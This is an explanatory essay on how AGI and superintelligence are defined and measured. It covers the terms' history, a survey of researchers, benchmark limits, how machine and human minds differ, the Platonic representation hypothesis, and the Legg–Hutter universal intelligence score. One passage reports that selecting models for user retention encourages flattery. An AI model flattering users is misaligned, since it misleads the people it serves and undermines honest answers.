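# Whether machine intelligence is one kind or many, and how to define and measure superintelligence as a goal

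## What intelligence, AGI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability, which most writers place at about human level. Artificial superintelligence, or simply superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI companies name both as goals, forecasters predict when they will arrive, and some lawmakers want to ban them. These groups have not agreed on what would make a machine count as either.

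The gap now matters in practice. OpenAI released a model called Astra on 3 September 2026 and said that AGI might have arrived with it or be close. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article from that month, Musser pointed out that some older definitions would put the arrival of AGI several years earlier, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. Studying Astra more closely would not remove that difference. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives an earlier example. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, critics and supporters largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

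The word "intelligence" is no clearer. John McCarthy, who coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". When he asked whether there was a solid definition that didn't depend on human intelligence, he answered "Not yet", because nobody could say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

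### Generality and level

Narrow AI is software for one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising images. General AI can take on many kinds, including tasks that nobody prepared it for. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, regardless of how well it does them. Musser gives the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word), which were barely articulate but general. A system can also be both narrow and weak. McCarthy complained in 2007 that Go programs were very bad players despite considerable effort. A system that was both general and far more capable than people would be a superintelligence.

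In *Superintelligent*, a 2016 reference entry, Yudkowsky grades the level of performance within a single domain as subhuman, par-human (about as good as most people), weakly superhuman (better than everyone most of the time), strongly superhuman (better than everyone by a significant margin) or optimal (impossible to improve on). The scale needs the last grade because some tasks leave no room for strongly superhuman performance. In noughts and crosses, for example, even a perfect player can only draw against a careful child. On this account, a superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain.

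Breadth and level of performance are separate axes, but anyone who measures breadth has to fix a level first. To say that a system can write poetry, for example, one must decide how bad a poem may be. The stricter the standard, the fewer tasks count as things the system can do. An early language model looks very general if any attempt counts, but hardly general at all if only professional work does.

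People also disagree about where to look for breadth. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) still classes generative AI, which produces text and images, as narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He accepts that developers train a language model on a single task, much as they train a chess engine on a single game. But predicting the next word of any text takes grammar and much knowledge of the world, and once a model can do it, users can ask it to do an open-ended range of things.

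People disagree about whether the training task or the range of uses makes a system narrow. If generality is the range of tasks a system can do, then the range of uses is the right test, and today's language models are much closer to general than narrow. How well and how evenly they perform across that range is a separate question. Some objections to calling them AGI concern neither range nor performance. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, said in the same article that a truly intelligent system should not need to devour the entire internet. His objection is about how much data a system needs to learn, a criterion that a definition of AGI may include or leave out.

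### Where the words came from

Superintelligence is an older idea than AGI and goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. His argument depends on the word "all" because designing machines is an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could in turn design better ones.

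The term "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper in which Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, warned that new technologies could set off an arms race. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace a person almost anywhere in industrial or military operations. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud thought that even a machine that only reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability from the start, because it would not tire and its owners could copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling.

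The phrase caught on only after other people came up with it independently. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond, and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper some years later. In the MIRI interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he recalled feeling that the term lacked pizazz. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but that name implied that every other program was weak, and philosophers knew it as John Searle's label for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

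Goertzel also liked the term "AGI" because it recalled the general factor, or *g*, of psychology, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in people's scores across different mental tests. The name therefore suggested that machine intelligence, too, might be one thing, which nobody had shown. But Goertzel conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, and in a separate paper he formally defined the generality of intelligence as distinct from its degree.

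The philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced Good's "ultraintelligent" with the word now in use. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much better than the best human brains in almost every field, including scientific creativity, social skills and wisdom. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are worse than a single brain at much else, such as holding a conversation in real time. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined it instead as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition no longer mentions the best brains, and it requires someone to choose which domains are of interest. Because it says "virtually all" where Good said "all", a machine could in principle meet it and still be poor at designing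 machines.

The distinction between AGI and superintelligence has since blurred. The early AGI researchers expected machines to pass through the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point", and keep improving. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence or want to know whether a machine is conscious. Commercial interests have also influenced how people use the term. Fortune (2026) reported that several companies that say they are racing toward AGI have a combined market value of more than $1 trillion, and that some computer scientists suspect vagueness suits these companies because it makes it easy to announce great strides. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a less cynical mechanism with a similar effect. Many definitions come from the companies themselves, and each tends to form around what that company's best model already does.

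### What researchers mean by "intelligence"

Specialists might still share a working sense of the word "intelligence", however companies use it. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) investigated this with a survey, reported in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. They drew up ten criteria, each with a one-line explanation, from later literature and a list of 72 definitions that Legg and others had collected from psychology, dictionaries and AI research. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they circulated a questionnaire through social media and mailing lists and received 303 complete responses from people in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics, cognitive science and other fields.

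The respondents mostly agreed on the criteria for intelligence. About 86% included generalisation (handling new types of data and situations), and about 83% each chose adaptability and reasoning. These choices hardly varied with field, occupation or career stage. Respondents disagreed more about whether actual machines are intelligent. About 29% agreed that current systems based on large language models were intelligent, and about 40% expected future systems built on similar technology to be. Roughly 77% of senior researchers rejected the label for current systems, whereas about half of the students and postdocs accepted it. Only 16% of all respondents named creating intelligent technology as a research goal, and they were more likely than the rest to consider existing systems intelligent. Most respondents (62%) said that no existing test measures intelligence adequately.

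The percentages probably overstate how much respondents agree on the criteria. "Reasoning" has no settled meaning either, and Højer and colleagues acknowledge that two people who tick it may mean different things by it. Only 55% ticked goal achievement, the core of McCarthy's definition, though the questionnaire described it more narrowly than he did. Another 86 people started the survey but did not finish it, and many stopped just after the background questions. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that even interested researchers find it hard to state what they mean.

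The sample is also skewed. Its members volunteered, 240 of them worked or studied in academia, and most had jobs in north-western Europe or North America. They were judging the models of late 2024, so the 29% is a poor guide to what they would say of Astra. The more durable finding is that researchers can endorse the same criteria and still disagree about whether a given machine meets them.

### What has to be settled, and for whom

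Intelligence realism is the view that intelligence is a single capacity by which all systems can be compared. On this view, a person, a crow and a language model each have some amount of it, and a superintelligence has much more. Intelligence pluralism is the view that the word covers many capacities which no one measure can combine, so a machine could surpass people on some of them and never on others. McCarthy leaned towards pluralism. He asked whether intelligence is a single thing and answered "No", because it involves many mechanisms and researchers had worked out how to give computers only some of them.

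A realist still has to decide what should count as the goal, because one capacity can have many levels, and "human level" could mean the level of a typical adult or of the best specialist in each field. Definitions of AGI also differ in the kind of ability they require. Bennett (2025) contrasts definitions that require human-level performance across a broad range of tasks with François Chollet's, which requires the ability to acquire new skills at least as well as a human does.

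Even before the goal is settled, researchers usually try to measure progress with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. It is saturated when the leading systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. Scores can also depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark in one harness and 55.4% in another. A claim that a model has reached a given score is therefore incomplete unless it names the harness.

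Not everyone needs these answers. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that he does not think it matters whether current models are generally intelligent. He is right for someone choosing a tool, who can judge it by its price and how well it does the job. Researchers whose goal is AGI do need the answers. Arseny Moskvichev of the Santa Fe Institute complained in the same article that "we don't know what we want", which leaves the field without a roadmap or a reliable way to recognise success.

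The way forecasters define advanced AI can change their predicted dates by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Better definitions would not end the disagreement, because Sarma and colleagues also found that people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different dates.

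Parties to a contract cannot leave the definition of AGI open in the same way. Briefly's *The Man Who Invented AGI* notes that a deal between OpenAI and Microsoft hinged on what happens if OpenAI achieves AGI. Under terms like these, money and rights can depend on whether someone is entitled to declare that it has. A legislature that wants to ban superintelligence has a harder task, because it must define superintelligence before anyone has built it, in words that a developer can check a project against and a court can apply.

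## How machine intelligence may differ from human intelligence

Most definitions of AGI and superintelligence measure a machine against people. This would be simple if machines had the human mix of abilities in smaller or larger amounts, but in 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman gave reasons to expect otherwise. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, he urged researchers to map the whole range of possible minds, of which human minds are one small part. He expected to find many separate divisions, rather than a smooth continuum or a single boundary between things with minds and things without them, because very different mechanisms can produce behaviour that looks intelligent.

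Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London and a scientist at DeepMind, took up Sloman's phrase "the space of possible minds" on the website Edge. He includes in this space animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. He uses the idea to ask which traits have to go together. In humans, awareness of one's surroundings comes with emotion and the capacity to suffer, but he can imagine a machine that is aware of its surroundings without having emotions or being able to suffer.

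Shanahan's example concerns consciousness, but abilities that occur together in humans may also occur separately in machines. A person who can solve a research-level problem in mathematics also knows that 9 is not prime. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes AI systems that made basic mistakes, such as claiming that all odd numbers are prime, yet could answer some complex problems more accurately than experts. People usually have both skills because of how they learn mathematics, and a machine that learned differently may have one without the other.

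The space of possible minds may be large, but the minds people build may still resemble their own, depending on what shapes them. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, Levin calls humans and today's AIs "just two data points", but he also argues that all agents have much in common, since they act on what they perceive to reach goals, can suffer damage, and have a limited view of the world.

### What training rewards

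In *The space of minds*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that the most important difference between human and machine intelligence is what each was optimised for. Natural selection favoured animals that stayed alive and reproduced in a dangerous physical world. It left them with fear, anger, curiosity and a drive for status. Social animals also devote much of their brainpower to working out what others think and whose side they are on.

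Large language models come from a different process. Developers first train a model to imitate human text, and Karpathy thinks everything else is added on top of this. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards answers that score well on set problems. Companies also test versions on users and keep those that bring people back, which encourages flattery. Karpathy expects the resulting abilities to be jagged, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. An animal that fails at any vital task may die, so natural selection works against weakness in all of them. Language models faced no comparable consequence when they miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

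This argument is from first principles, and its strawberry example is weaker than it looks. Language models receive text in chunks that are often several letters long, so their input doesn't directly show how a word is spelled. Evolution also leaves gaps in ability. People are slow at long division, presumably because their ancestors never needed it to survive. A more defensible version of the claim is that selection and training each build the abilities they test, and that they test different ones.

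In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured skills faster than skills that are hard to quantify. He also writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by focusing on it more, but gives priority to other work. This suggests that a model's strengths depend partly on what its developer can measure and what the developer chooses to work on.

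### Hardware and way of existing

A brain and its memories are tied to one body, but an AI system is software, so its owners can run it on any sufficiently powerful computer, pause it for as long as they like and copy it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), argues that this gives digital intelligence six advantages, all of which grow as computers improve.

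Three of the differences are in speed and size. The first is input and output. A language model can already take in several books in seconds. The second is internal processing, which more computing power can speed up by running steps faster or running more of them in parallel. The third is memory. A machine's working memory can be far larger than a person's, and today's models have memorised large parts of the internet. A person with these abilities would read, think and remember far more than other people but might still have a recognisably human mind.

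The others have no close human counterpart. Because the software does not depend on one machine, a system could move to better hardware, perhaps while it is running. Its owners can make exact copies of both its code and what it has learned, so they can back it up, start thousands of copies and stop them again. The copies can also share experience, and identical copies can even pool the raw adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings. But Genewein and colleagues note that sharing has a limit, because a recording of someone else's decisions does not always contain enough information about cause and effect to teach a system to make good decisions itself.

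These properties make it harder to compare one machine with one person, since the result depends on how many copies are running and how fast. Some writers would count a large collective of copies as a single superintelligence. Death would also matter less for a system that its owners can restore from a backup. But today's models use only part of this potential. As Karpathy points out, a person learns continuously, whereas a typical language model starts each session from the same fixed settings, processes some text and stops. A copy of the model therefore contains mostly the results of training and very little that resembles a person's lifetime of experience. Digital hardware also has drawbacks. Analogue computation, in which physical quantities vary continuously, could in principle use less energy, and a digital system has to convert signals whenever it interacts with the physical world.

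Slow communication may even have helped people develop abstract concepts. In a 2024 argument summarised by Genewein and colleagues, machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence compares how much a system can process internally with how much it can take in and send out, a ratio he calls the embodiment factor. It is high in humans, who think a great deal but speak and read slowly. Lawrence argues that to predict and cooperate with one another despite this limit, people have to build rich internal models of the world and of other minds, and compress what they know into layers of abstract concepts. A computer has a low ratio and can send raw data, so it may not need such concepts. It may never develop them, or it may form much finer-grained ones.

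Networks may form abstractions for reasons other than the one Lawrence gives. A network has to predict cases it has never encountered, which it can't do just by storing examples. Training on human writing also exposes it to abstractions that people have already made. Genewein and colleagues accept that large models seem able to reason with human concepts, but consider it unclear whether this fully overcomes the problem.

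### Why machines might resemble people anyway

The most obvious reason to expect machine intelligence to resemble human intelligence is that language models are trained on human data. Karpathy calls these models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but adds that the contact is muddled because they learn from human artefacts. A system that learns to predict what people write has to pick up a good deal about what people believe, want and consider similar.

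A more ambitious argument would apply even to machines that never read human text. All minds have to deal with the same world, so the successful ones may come to represent it in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the idea grew out of meetings that began in early 2023, when researchers knew that larger networks did better at many tasks but not why.

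A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. Two networks rarely use the same numbers, but they can still agree about which inputs are alike. To measure this, researchers give both networks the same set of items, or give pictures to one and the matching captions to the other. For each item they find the *k* nearest neighbours in each network and count how many appear on both lists:

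score = (number of shared neighbours) / *k*

The average over all items is 1 if the networks agree completely. For unrelated networks it is about *k*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of items. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, this is roughly 0.01.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different designs, training tasks and data. The models that did well on a range of visual tasks represented images more similarly to one another than the weak ones did. Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models. The best match scored only 0.16 out of 1. That is well above chance, but the two models still differed on more than four in five of the examples they represented as most similar to a given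 one. Huh and colleagues left open whether this gap was noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that neural networks should represent data in increasingly similar ways as they scale. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions when several fit the data.

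For an idealised world, Huh and colleagues also showed mathematically why convergence should occur. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations, *a* and *b*, tend to occur close together in time. In its best solution, the similarity between them equals, up to a constant,

log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ]

which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. Now suppose that every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one description, and the other way round. The probabilities are then the same for images, descriptions and events, so a network that learns from images and one that learns from text arrive at the same similarities. Real data breaks this condition. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to see what picture would convey "I believe in the freedom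 of speech".

The hypothesis is relevant to people because brains model the same world as networks do. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains share the representation on which networks converge, whatever makes networks' representations more alike should also make them more like those of brains. Some evidence supports this. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from the words that occur together in text and, separately, from the colours that occur together in photographs. Both methods roughly reproduced the layout of human colour perception. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models converge on distinctions that fit human judgements. The text-based results are weaker evidence than the image-based ones, since a language model may inherit those distinctions from the people who wrote its training data.

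### Tests of convergence

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that networks are less alike than the 2024 results suggested, because common measures can show similarity where there is none. On measures of overall arrangement, networks that use more numbers to represent each input score higher by chance. Networks with more layers also score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between items many times and recalculated the score each time, including the search for the best layers. They counted only scores higher than shuffling would normally produce. Most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement then disappeared. Different networks still tended to place the same items near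 each other, but the distances between items no longer matched.

Comparing models on more items tests for finer agreement. In a small set, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car in both networks. With millions of items, it may be a car in the same pose in a vision model, but a caption about the same model of car in a language model. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the score between an image model and a text model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Any two models are less likely to share the same ten neighbours among millions of items, but pairs of the same type still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. The image and text models also kept their agreement when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours instead of the nearest ten. The two types of model therefore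 share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did better on reasoning benchmarks without a corresponding rise in how closely they matched a vision model. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) attributes much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the match with a vision model correlated at 0.46 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when the captions were short, noisy text from Wikipedia. With detailed captions written for the purpose, the correlation rose to 0.66. It was still 0.59 when the researchers cut these captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone does not explain the rise. The match did not correlate significantly with scores on a set of maths problems. Match scores between image and text models were just above 0.3 at best,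 against about 0.5 between models of the same type. These tests again used about a thousand items and ten neighbours, so they strengthen the case for broad agreement but don't address the finding about detail.

Systems with similar representations might still reason differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that language models agree mainly in the layers that process the input, before they reach a decision, and agree most on hard problems where their reasoning fails. On one widely used measure of similarity, untrained networks with random settings scored 0.864 and trained ones scored 0.612, so a shared design can produce a high score without any learning. Gröger and colleagues found that a network's width inflates this measure, among others, so neither number is a good estimate of how much the networks have in common.

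Two other experiments found agreement between models that extends beyond the input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identified the internal direction that most increases a text-only model's tendency to produce a given word, and found that a single rotation largely maps such directions onto those of a model that handles images. Adding a rotated direction to one region of an image's representation made the second model name a different object there. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) joined parts of separately trained models that predict how an environment will change. A simple mapping between the parts preserved planning performance in several pairs, although the models' architecture set limits.

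These results are compatible if networks share a broad map of the world and link it to words and simple actions in similar ways, but solve hard problems differently. Even the evidence for a shared map needs care. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a stronger test of what an internal state is about, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. The networks are also a narrow sample of Sloman's space. Huh and colleagues concede that researchers often set out to imitate human reasoning, and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available hardware. Such networks may therefore converge as much because of their designers' habits as because of the world they model.

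### The "alien mind"

In his essay, Pachocki calls AI "grown more than designed", because developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times and then study the result, much as neuroscientists study a brain. The resulting system works through abstract concepts and can simulate parts of human behaviour, but nobody can fully describe how it works as a whole. Pachocki concludes that this intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". It only has to surpass people in enough respects to be very useful or very dangerous, and as it surpasses them in more respects, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable it is.

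Machine intelligence can originate differently from human intelligence and still turn out similar, which is why researchers study convergence. Pachocki's practical point holds even so. A system that can break into almost any computer network is dangerous whether or not it understands jokes, and a definition of superintelligence that requires matching people at everything would exclude some systems that are already dangerous.

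*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several senses in which a machine might be "alien". It might have an unfamiliar origin and profile of capabilities, which is how Pierucci and colleagues read Pachocki. It might have goals that conflict with human ones, or produce ideas that people can understand but were unlikely to think of. Pierucci and colleagues are most interested in a stronger possibility, that a model uses internal distinctions for which humans have no concept. They argue that there are more possible distinctions among a model's internal states than there are finite descriptions. This shows that such distinctions could exist, but they leave whether trained models use any as an open empirical question. Their argument also exposes a gap in the case for resemblance, because two networks could converge on a distinction that people are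 unable to grasp.

Klowden and Tao prefer a comparison with Copernicus. Astronomers once put the Earth at the centre of the universe and later learned that it is one planet among many. People have likewise treated human intelligence as the centre, they suggest, and are now discovering or creating other "planets" of intelligence, comparable to their own in many ways and distinct in others. They see no need to argue about which one is the centre. Their example of the difference comes from mathematics, where AI systems can find correct proofs without the usual human practice of trying special cases and then generalising. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A computer verified its proofs, but they contained redundant or inexplicable steps.

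Comparing intelligences to planets removes humans from the centre but doesn't settle how the planets relate to one another. Astronomers can still rank planets by mass, and the same laws of physics apply on all of them.

### Mechanism, pattern and kind

People who call machine intelligence different may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. One is that it has a different mechanism, meaning that it works differently and came about differently. Hardly anyone disputes this about today's AI, even if networks and brains turn out to share some broad representations. But a difference in mechanism implies little about what a system can do, just as a quartz watch and a clockwork watch work differently but tell the same time.

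Testing can show whether machines have a different pattern of abilities from people. The mistakes that Klowden and Tao describe are evidence that they do, as is Pachocki's remark that measurable skills improve fastest. Individual examples go out of date quickly, because developers can train a model to avoid a known mistake. The pattern matters most when a machine takes an exam designed for people. A bar exam tests a small part of what a lawyer does, and it works because people who pass usually have many of the other skills too. A machine that passes may lack those other skills, so they have to be tested separately.

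A stronger claim is that machine intelligence differs from human intelligence in kind rather than in amount. An unusual pattern of abilities isn't enough to establish this, since a novelist and an engineer also have different strengths, and few people would say they have different kinds of intelligence. In a decathlon, one points table ranks athletes who excel at different events, but someone had to decide how many points a long jump is worth. Realists and pluralists disagree about whether any single ranking of minds must also depend on such a choice.

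## Deciding whether one scale can rank all intelligences

A decathlon has an official table for converting results in different events into points, but there is no official table for combining mental abilities into one score. Realists think there is a correct table to discover, while pluralists think any table is somebody's choice. The dispute affects superintelligence as a goal because calling a machine far more intelligent than people suggests that minds can be ranked, with people and machines in the same ranking.

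### Realism and pluralism

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) divides both the realist and the pluralist view into claims about what intelligence is, how people can know about it and whether they can rank systems by it.

| Question | Realism | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| What is intelligence? | One computational process, which every intelligent system carries out more or less well | Many processes with no common measure |
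| How can people know about it? | Science can discover the process and describe it in general terms | People can understand each process only in the setting that shaped it |
| Can people rank systems by it? | Yes, by how closely each system approximates the process | No, because there is no universal standard |

A researcher can hold a mixture of these claims, for example by believing that intelligence is one process but still testing each ability separately because nobody has a universal test. Larger language models tend to do better on many tasks at once. A realist may see this as progress towards one general ability, whereas a pluralist may conclude only that developers have become good at raising benchmark scores.

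Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the dispute with desert ants. An ant tracks how far and in which directions it has walked, and uses this to work out the way home. The method suits a desert without landmarks, but it would do badly in a forest, which has obstacles to avoid and landmarks to use. Realists must therefore accept either that no method is best everywhere, or that the best method depends on the surroundings, in which case it is hard to call it universal.

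A realist can reply that ants and people use different methods for the same abstract problem of planning a good route under uncertainty. A pluralist would answer that human observers impose the category of "route planning", and that the ant just follows a procedure that evolution happened to favour. On this view, ants and people are different agents in different surroundings, so they do not face the same problem.

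The pluralist answer goes too far, because different kinds of minds can be compared on the same task. An observer can set an ant and a person down at the same spot in the desert and record which of them finds the way back, even if the ant has no idea of route planning. But a single scale for all minds also requires deciding how much each task counts, such as crossing a desert relative to crossing a forest, and a comparison on one task can't settle that.

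Pluralism also has a problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If people may judge each creature only by how well it copes with its own surroundings, every surviving species counts as intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that other properties would then be more useful to study, such as how dangerous a system is to others or how efficiently it works. A milder pluralist can avoid the problem by comparing systems one ability at a time and denying only that there is a correct way to combine the results.

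### The Legg–Hutter score

The most direct answer to a pluralist would be to produce a single scale that ranks all intelligences. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Legg suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Hutter had developed a mathematical theory of ideal agents. They started with the informal definition that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into a formula.

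An agent is anything that acts, whether a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment is a task or world that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, which are numbers showing how well the agent is doing. A chess environment, for example, could pay a reward for winning. The agent's score is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in a set *E*. The symbols have these meanings:

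- Υ(*π*), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the intelligence of agent *π*.
- *E* contains every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment *μ*, from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
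- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. When an IQ test shows 2, 4, 6, 8, people regard 10 as the intelligent answer, even though a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Under this weighting, an agent that looks for simple patterns first will do well on average.

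Narrow systems get low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would earn a high reward in one fairly complex environment and little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter reason that it would score lower than a very basic learner that records which actions have led to reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one, because such a learner can pick up easy patterns in a great many environments. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank, but they suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

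Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build, and they offer an approximation. A quantity can be real even if people can only estimate it, so this problem is less serious than the one with the weights.

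### How the weights can choose the winner

Suppose there are only two tasks, chess and translation. System A scores 0.9 at chess and 0.2 at translation, and system B scores 0.5 and 0.7.

| Weight of chess | Weight of translation | A's total | B's total | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.56 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.64 | B |

In the top row, for example, A's total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The systems are the same in every row, but A is ahead when chess has more than five-ninths of the weight, and B is ahead below that.

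Legg and Hutter wanted to remove human judgment from this choice by basing the weights on program length. But a program's length depends on the computer that runs it. Anyone who uses Kolmogorov complexity has to pick a reference machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, which is much like picking a programming language. If the chess program is one bit shorter than the translation program on the chosen machine, chess gets two-thirds of the weight and A ranks above B. The ranking reverses on a machine where the translation program is one bit shorter.

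Switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, enough for one machine to imitate the other. This matters little for very long programs, but a 20-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of a million, and short programs dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100.

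Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference machine could reorder the agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) showed how large the effect can be if there is no limit on the choice of machine. For any theoretical agent that earns the highest possible score on one machine, another machine can give 99.9% of the weight to a single environment that punishes the agent's usual first action. That action leads to no reward ever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward. On the new machine, the agent scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. A similar method can bring any policy that a computer could follow, including doing nothing, close to the top score. Leike and Hutter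 conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

Such machines are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule that a realist could use to exclude them and keep only natural ones. One idea is to require that a machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but someone still has to choose the standard machine.

People can also question the preference for simplicity, whichever machine they use. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Someone who mainly wants an AI to choose medical treatments, for instance, has no reason to care most about the environments with the shortest programs. Legg and Hutter showed that a single scale is possible, but not that theirs is correct, since other scales of the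 same form rank agents differently.

### The case against linear models

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence almost as Legg and Hutter do but reach the opposite conclusion. They reject what they call the linear model, which places all intelligent beings at least roughly on one line, with AI moving along it from narrow to human-level to superintelligent.

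The first objections are to the human-level mark. It shifts, because people stopped treating chess as a peak of intellect once machines had mastered it. It is vague, because nobody knows how to weigh a machine's strengths against its weaknesses. It is also arguably unprincipled, since apes presumably have general intelligence too and nobody uses them as the standard. These are fair complaints about the mark, but they don't rule out a single scale, just as people can disagree about where "hot" begins and still agree about which of two days was hotter.

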